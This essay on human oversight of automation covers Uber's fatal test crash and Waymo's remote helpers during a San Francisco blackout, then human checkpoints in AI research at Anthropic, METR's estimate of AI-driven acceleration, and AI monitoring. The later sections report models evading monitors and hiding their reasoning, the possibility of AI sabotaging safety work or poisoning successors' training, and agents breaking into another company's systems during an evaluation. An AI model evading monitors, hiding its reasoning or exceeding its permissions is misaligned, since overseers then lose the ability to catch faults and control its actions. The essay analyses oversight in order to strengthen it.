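The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively, and lacking measures against complacency, all because of a poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

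The NTSB does not assign blame or legal liability, and the law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Still, the order of its findings matters because it puts the person's lapse first and the system that depended on her second.

The NTSB's own reasoning supports reversing that order, although there is a case for keeping it, since she knew the rule and had time to act, and most operators were presumably not watching television. On monitoring automation for failures, the NTSB writes that "humans are very poor at this task". Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe and had already caught 18 using phones across its test sites. It could not have known which operator would look down at the wrong moment, but it had good reason to expect that one eventually would. Because this failure was predictable, the operator needed to be backed up by another safeguard, and Uber had removed two.

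When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. It limited them to four hours a shift in the driver's seat, and tested at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. A new camera system alerted both the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away from the road for several seconds. These changes allowed for inattention, but putting a second person in each car meant giving up the extra cars Uber had been able to run with one operator in each.

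### Helpers who wait for a question

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote helpers do not continuously monitor any car. When the software is uncertain, it sends a question to a helper, who replies with advice that the software can use or reject. The car triggers each of these checks itself, so the arrangement works only if the software can detect its own uncertainty.

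Remote help would not have saved Herzberg. Uber's software kept making definite predictions that were wrong, and treated the situation as an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. A signal delay of 0.15 seconds each way would have left a remote helper 0.9 seconds to understand the scene and answer. Remote help suits a car that can stop and wait, but situations that need a faster response need an automatic one, as Bainbridge argued for industrial plants.

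As of February 17, 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote helpers on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The Voice of San Francisco reports that they work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. The helpers cannot steer, brake or accelerate the cars. A specialist team based in the United States handles crashes and contact with emergency services. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some US staff could prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but had done so only in training. Tesla gives its remote staff more control, letting them drive a car at up to 10 mph.

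In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies, including Tesla, how often their vehicles needed help from a person and how long a vehicle waited before someone began to respond. According to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), all seven refused to disclose how often. On response times, Waymo gave a median of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Those figures cover only the time a signal takes to travel one way and leave out the time a car spends waiting for a free helper, which could be much longer.

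Waymo's other figures put a rough ceiling on how often its cars can request help. It provides over 400,000 rides a week, or about 40 a minute. If each request took a helper 30 seconds, 70 helpers could handle 140 requests a minute, so the cars could average at most about 3.5 requests per ride, and the real average may be far lower.

A helper can also be wrong, and the software doesn't always catch the mistake. Every company assured the senator that its software would ignore dangerous advice, but his report cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a helper gave it incorrect information. A single incident can't show how often this happens.

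### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a helper a request to confirm that it can go, and stays where it is until someone answers. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

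In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says it detected dark signals from about noon and had no notable problems for several hours. At about 3 p.m. it began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At around 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume and helpers took longer to reply. Some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

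Waymo attributes the timing to the growing number of dark junctions its cars met as the power cut went on. The sun also set shortly before 5 p.m., which may have made unlit junctions harder to judge, although Waymo doesn't mention this.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of the stops, the car then drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. The filing counts stops, which averaged nearly two per car, so SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, overstates the number of cars when it describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo also says that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, most of them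 evidently without a long stop.

The stops still caused harm. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. City staff trying to get cars moved faced a second queue on Waymo's hotline for emergency services. They called it 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor got through by contacting Waymo's executives himself.

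Three weeks later, Waymo declined to tell the commission how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo released the number of stops on January 30.

### When a thousand cars ask the same question

Waymo has not published how many requests it received or how long they took to answer, so the following example is hypothetical. A company has 70 helpers who each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. Each of its 3,000 cars sends a request about once every half hour, for a total of 100 a minute.

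That looks like plenty of helpers. If the cars ask for help for unrelated reasons, such as a double-parked van in one street and a fallen branch in another, the number of requests per minute stays fairly steady. It would exceed 140 in fewer than one minute in 10,000, and the helpers would catch up almost immediately.

Then the lights go out around 1,000 of the cars, and each of those now asks after every five minutes of driving. They send 200 requests a minute to people who can clear 140, so the backlog at first grows by 60 a minute. It doesn't grow forever, because a car that is already waiting sends no further requests. If the helpers had only these 1,000 cars to deal with, the queue would settle when the cars sent requests exactly as fast as the helpers could clear them:

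1,000 / (5 + stop) = 140

Each stop then lasts 2.1 minutes, including the 30 seconds of help, and about 300 cars are standing still at any moment. But the other 2,000 cars still need help once every half hour, and they share the same helpers:

1,000 / (5 + stop) + 2,000 / (30 + stop) = 140

Now each stop lasts 6.7 minutes.

| Situation | Requests per minute at first | Length of each stop | Cars stopped at any moment |
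|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, 3,000 cars | 100 | 0.5 minutes | About 50 |
| Power cut, only the 1,000 affected cars | 200 | 2.1 minutes | 300 |
| Power cut, whole fleet | 267 | 6.7 minutes | About 940 |

More than a third of the 940 are outside the power cut, possibly in other cities, and are waiting because the helpers who would normally answer them are busy. The company could answer these cars first, but then the stops in the blackout would last even longer. The example also leaves out cars blocked by other robotaxis, which would add to the delays.

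Staffing for average demand works only when the cars have different problems at different times. A power cut gives a thousand cars the same problem at once, as would a flood, a street parade or a faulty software update. To keep up with 267 requests a minute, the company would need at least 134 helpers, nearly twice as many as it has, and most of them would have nothing to do on other days.

A cheaper remedy is to have one person who knows that the district has lost power answer for all thousand cars, since they all need nearly the same answer. This works only if the system can apply that answer to every car. If it handles each car separately, 70 people have to give the same answer thousands of times. A commentator writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society raised a related problem after seeing pictures of robotaxis blocking one another. Clearing such a jam may mean moving particular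 cars first, which is hard for helpers who see each car in isolation.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo adopted something close to the cheaper remedy. Its staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives every car there more context and reduces how many confirmations it requests. The Waymo filing also describes a new internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The alert's speed matters because, in the simpler version of the hypothetical example, with only the 1,000 affected cars, the queue nearly reaches its full length within 15 minutes. In San Francisco, almost an hour passed between the surge and the suspension of the service.

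When people mark a region, they set the conditions for all crossings instead of approving each one, much as Sumner did when he changed the instructions for his 64 copies of Claude. This carries the same risk, since a mistaken setting affects every car at once. It also removes a check whose value depends on how often helpers told a car not to go, which Waymo has not disclosed. If helpers nearly always said yes, the confirmations added little safety and blocked a lot of streets, but if they often said no, cars that request fewer confirmations will sometimes go when they shouldn't.

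At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had also increased training for its hotline staff and set up a system for prioritizing problems. According to SFCTA, Waymo would not say when it would be able to respond faster. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who had called for the hearing, compared the hotline wait of about 50 minutes with the 30 seconds that he said the law requires.

Neither change deals with where a car waits. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that a truck whose request goes unanswered would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. A company has to judge its fallback by what happens when the whole fleet uses it, because standing still at a junction is a reasonable precaution for one car on a quiet street but a poor one for several hundred cars on the routes that ambulances use.

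### Vehicles with nobody at the wheel

By early 2026, other companies besides Waymo were running vehicles without an operator on board. Aurora and May Mobility, which runs shuttle and ride services, both described driverless fleets in their letters to the senator. His report says that Motional's cars typically still had a person inside. Aurora has retrained some of its former vehicle operators, who hold commercial licences, as remote helpers who answer queries from many trucks instead of watching one.

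The companies disagree about how long a person can do this work well. Aurora's helpers work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and get ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked. Answering questions is less monotonous than watching a road, so long shifts may impair helpers less than they would someone in a test car, but neither company published measurements of its helpers' accuracy.

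Better software also changes the problems that helpers handle. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions were about getting past unusual stationary obstacles. Improved software has cut that share to about 6%. The change suggests that the easy, repetitive questions disappear first, which leaves helpers with more varied problems and less practice at each. Because these figures are shares, they don't show whether the total number of interactions fell.

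Safety data for the whole arrangement is limited. Waymo told the March hearing that its cars had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse in San Francisco than human drivers do. If that is roughly right, the benefit is large and would far outweigh the harm from one bad evening. But the figure comes from the company and covers only crashes, so it leaves out problems such as an ambulance stuck behind a stationary car. It also measures the software and the helpers together, so it can't show whether the cars would be as safe with half as many helpers or with fewer requests for confirmation.

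A clean record can mislead when serious accidents are rare. Nuro, another of the seven companies, reports 1.7 million autonomous miles without an at-fault incident, but human drivers would also be very unlikely to kill anyone in that distance. In the 18 months before Tempe, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, in 33 of which another vehicle hit the Uber. Nobody could have learned from those numbers that the software couldn't predict a pedestrian crossing mid-block, or that an operator was watching television.

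Senator Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate remote assistance. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) says he is also preparing a bill that would set standards for where helpers work, what qualifications they need and how long signals take, and would require companies to report more. The reporting could be the most useful part. Moving every helper to the United States would save Waymo's cars about a tenth of a second per signal, while the stops that blocked San Francisco lasted at least two minutes. If companies had to publish how long cars wait for an answer, both on average and on the worst day of the year, the figures would reveal a shortage of helpers before the next power cut.

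## Human checkpoints in automated AI research

Unlike driverless cars, AI models help build their successors, so a mistake that human reviewers miss can end up in the next model.

Most AI research is a loop in which somebody proposes an experiment, writes the code, runs it, judges the result and chooses what to try next. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would do better at arithmetic if its training data contained fewer duplicates. She writes a program to remove them, trains a small model on the cleaned data and compares its scores with those of a model trained on the original data. If the new model scores higher, she has to decide whether the improvement is real, and whether to repeat the experiment on a larger model or look at something else.

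An agent doing AI research could stop for approval of the idea, the code, the computing time and the conclusion. If its own work takes an hour per cycle and each of these four approvals takes two hours, a full cycle takes nine hours. The agent then completes fewer than three cycles a day, even if people answer through the night, compared with 24 without the approvals.

### Where people still decide

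By June 2026, Anthropic considered Claude at least as good as skilled people at running an experiment that someone else had specified, but much worse at choosing what to work on. In one of the company's regular tests, Claude gets code that trains a small model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The test needs no human judgement while Claude works, because Anthropic sets the goal and the checks in advance.

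Another project, on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, left more to the agents. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. Claude agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, so the 97% would have been misleading if nobody had asked whether the method worked outside the experiment.

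Anthropic's staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can follow up. As a result, a backlog of decisions about what to pursue has begun to form, in addition to the code already waiting for review.

### How much of the work Claude leads

In its September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic set out to measure how much of its research and development AI performs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's share on a six-level scale devised by the research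 group Epoch AI.

At the second-highest level of automation, AI does most of a task from a general instruction, and a person monitors the work rather than directing it. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the work this way in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI. None reached the top level, where AI works without human involvement.

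A few doubtful ratings could not explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, but Claude was rating Claude, and a systematic bias would affect the whole estimate. The mix of tasks matters too. Anthropic says its people use Claude for work that nobody would otherwise have done. If July's list contained many such tasks, part of the rise came from new work rather than work people had handed over.

The figure also depends on what a lab counts. If another lab found that most of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, that would be compatible with Claude leading 26% of Anthropic's work, because someone who supervises a task that Claude leads might well count as steering it. A code change is also usually much smaller than a research task, so a lab could have many code changes that needed no human involvement and still have no research tasks that ran without people.

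### Whether the model chooses better than the researcher

If people's remaining advantage is in choosing the next step, the size of that advantage matters. Anthropic looked through Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked them to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

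Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller. The more serious limitation, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that the researcher had chosen badly at all of these moments, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of looking better.

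Anthropic therefore repeated the test on 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, and there the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The two results together give a rough idea of what would happen if the model chose every step. If a share w of the researcher's choices are weak, and ties are ignored, the model does better more than half the time only when:

0.64w + 0.20(1 − w) > 0.5

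This requires w to be above 68%, and presumably few researchers go wrong that often. The model would be more useful as a second opinion, but the researcher would have to recognise at the time which suggestion to follow, whereas Anthropic sorted the good moments from the bad ones with hindsight.

### METR's estimate of the pace

Figures on who does the work don't show whether the research is going faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use.

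METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

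METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025. The pace is now about 1.9 times the old one, and on a crude split of that increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. But AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Researchers told METR of "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon.

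Readers can't check a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying it could help other AI developers. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

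An earlier episode shows why outside access was still useful. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

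In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Cotra reports that Anthropic said in a securities filing the same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and she reads METR's assessment as showing that it already had. A threshold like this is a checkpoint for the whole company, and outsiders had been relying on a summary that understated how close the company was to it. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says more broadly that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies.

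### What eight times more code implies

Before METR's assessment, Thomas Kwa, a researcher there, tried to work out the speed of research from a figure that Anthropic had already published, the eightfold rise in code merged per person. His simplest model assumes that AI speeds up coding and nothing else:

research speedup = (increase in code output)^(share of time spent coding)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the speedup is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Amdahl's law would cap the gain at twofold, since half of the work is no faster. The gain can be larger in Kwa's model because extra code can partly stand in for other work. A researcher who can easily run eight versions of an experiment doesn't need to think so hard about which one to run.

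Kwa also considered the case where code cannot replace any other work. Even if coding took no time, researchers could then only double their other work by giving it all their time, and they would need only twice as much code to go with it. An eightfold rise in code would be possible only if much of it were useless. When Kwa varied how easily code replaces other work across a plausible range, his result stayed between 2.75 and 2.91. It fell to between 2.3 and 2.7 when he assumed that AI speeds up routine code more than important code. His central estimate is about 2.5.

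The estimate's weak point is the code. If AI takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, a figure Kwa calls sketchy, the estimate drops to around two. Some of the code may also have little value. A reader commenting on Kwa's post described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the model, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

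The model assumes that all work other than coding, including reviewing other people's code, stays at its old level. If researchers used to spend a tenth of their week on review, reviewing eight times as much code with the same care would take 80% of the week. A lab can therefore reach the 2.8 only if it reviews each line less carefully or has software do most of the reviewing.

When researchers work faster, progress does not speed up by as much, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Estimates of how much faster they must work to double the overall pace vary so widely that staff productivity is a poor guide to how fast a lab's models are improving. Kwa, using a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, gets 3.5 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it at around 5 and interprets a statement by Anthropic as implying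 about 40. Cotra estimates 4 to 9 at first and perhaps 10 by now, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

### Why a missed error could do more harm here

Bad training data is harder to undo than a faulty code change, which engineers can revert, because training spreads the data's influence through the whole model. By the time anyone notices the problem, the faulty model may also have written training data for its successor, graded the successor's answers and reviewed the code that trains it.

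The fault could be an ordinary error, such as a grading program that rewards long answers. The model could also have learned to pursue something other than what its developers intended. Anthropic worries that such cases, which are rare in today's models, could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood. The essay *Measuring AI R&D Automation* raises the possibility that AI systems could deliberately sabotage safety experiments or poison the training of later models.

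Faster research makes these faults harder to catch in time. Suppose a subtle fault takes five months of use to discover. A lab that starts training a new model every eight months will find the fault before it starts training the successor. If the lab doubles its pace to a new model every four months, and the fault still takes five months to discover, it will find the fault a month after the successor's training began.

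A slow human check also holds back the whole process, which is a drawback in ordinary software but may be a benefit in AI research, because it gives people time to find faults and safety researchers time to catch up. The British government's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to oversee AI systems, and that risks were now emerging during development itself. But a review queue delays safety experiments as much as any others, and it no longer slows research once somebody decides to skip it.

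So far, the argument that faults compound is based more on how training works than on examples. Anthropic also considers it possible that well-aligned models would find solutions to these problems that people have missed, or would be wise enough to halt development if they couldn't.

### What it costs to keep them

A human checkpoint doesn't work if the reviewer has no time to think. A researcher who approves 200 experiments a day is much like the testers in Anthropic's permission-prompt study, who approved most of the dangerous commands. Software did far better than the testers, and it can examine every experiment at any hour. These are strong arguments against human approval of routine experiments, but they are much weaker for decisions that come up a few times a year, such as whether to start training a new model, because people have time to prepare.

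The other objection is competition. Anthropic argues that if one lab paused alone, it would change which lab led without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. A meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a lab that continued in secret could take the lead. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. According to a post on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

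Anthropic would lose money by stopping alone, so it has an interest in this argument, though the argument may still be right. But it applies to pausing, and most checkpoints take far less time than a pause. A week of human review before each new model takes up 4% of a six-month cycle, or 8% of a three-month one. That delay is very unlikely to make a lab fall behind its competitors. Approving every step of every experiment, however, could cut a lab's output by nearly nine-tenths, as in the example of the agent that waits two hours for each answer. The sensible compromise is to let agents run the experiments and require human approval for the few decisions that are hard to undo. This works only if the experiments themselves can't do serious harm before one of those decisions comes up.

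### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic sketches three ways this could go, and people have a different job in each.

In one scenario, the trend stalls, perhaps because larger training runs do not produce the judgement that makes a great researcher, or because chips and electricity run short. People would still choose the experiments and would have the most time to improve their checks. Anthropic thinks this unlikely because no capability it measures has levelled off yet. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

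In the scenario Anthropic considers most likely, AI does most of the development while people set the direction and judge the results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. If all 100 spent 40 hours a week only on checking, each would have 24 minutes to review what one person would once have done in a week, or about two and a half minutes at the higher figure. They would have to judge the results from summaries, which AI would probably write.

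In the third scenario, AI systems design and build their own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Computing power would determine the pace of progress, and people would mostly oversee and verify the work of an expanding "virtual lab", as Anthropic calls it. Anthropic is least certain in this scenario about whether the models would remain aligned, and it concedes that people might not manage to build the tools needed to find out.

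A lab could drift from the second scenario into the third without anyone deciding to. Researchers who accept the model's suggestion 99 times out of 100 still officially set the direction. A lab could check for this drift by counting how often its researchers overrule the model and how often they turn out to be right when they do.

### Whether monitoring can replace approval

Anthropic already relies on monitoring for nearly everything its agents do. IT之家 reports that in August 2026 one system checked over a billion agent decisions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. Another system reads finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. People review the 50 or so with the highest priority, which at an hour each would be little more than one full-time job.

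People therefore see one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, chosen by the software's ranking. They could also read random transcripts to find out what the software misses, but this works poorly for rare problems. Reading 50 a week for a year would give only about a 23% chance of finding a problem that occurs in one transcript in 10,000. Planting known problems, as Anthropic's vendor did with dangerous commands, would be more informative. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

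Monitors are usually AI models that read an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works, and they may also be losing some of that information. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. In some tests, recent models were also more likely to evade a monitor that saw only their actions. AISI doesn't think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind these findings, that some of the changes came faster than they had anticipated.

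In some of these tests, researchers had told the models to evade the monitors, so the results are better evidence of what models can do than of what they tend to do. But agents have also caused trouble without such instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation, and METR later investigated the incident.

Monitoring and approval can work together, since a monitor can stop an agent and call for a person, as AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains. For experiments that a lab can stop and repeat, this arrangement is probably better than having a person approve each one. It is a poor substitute for approval before a new model's training begins, because the faults that matter most then are the ones the monitors have already missed. A person has to look for those faults separately, early enough to delay the training if they find any.

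Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff, so that they can verify safety practices and report incidents. The evaluators will also be short of time, and could learn more by testing the monitors than by reading a few more of the agents' transcripts.
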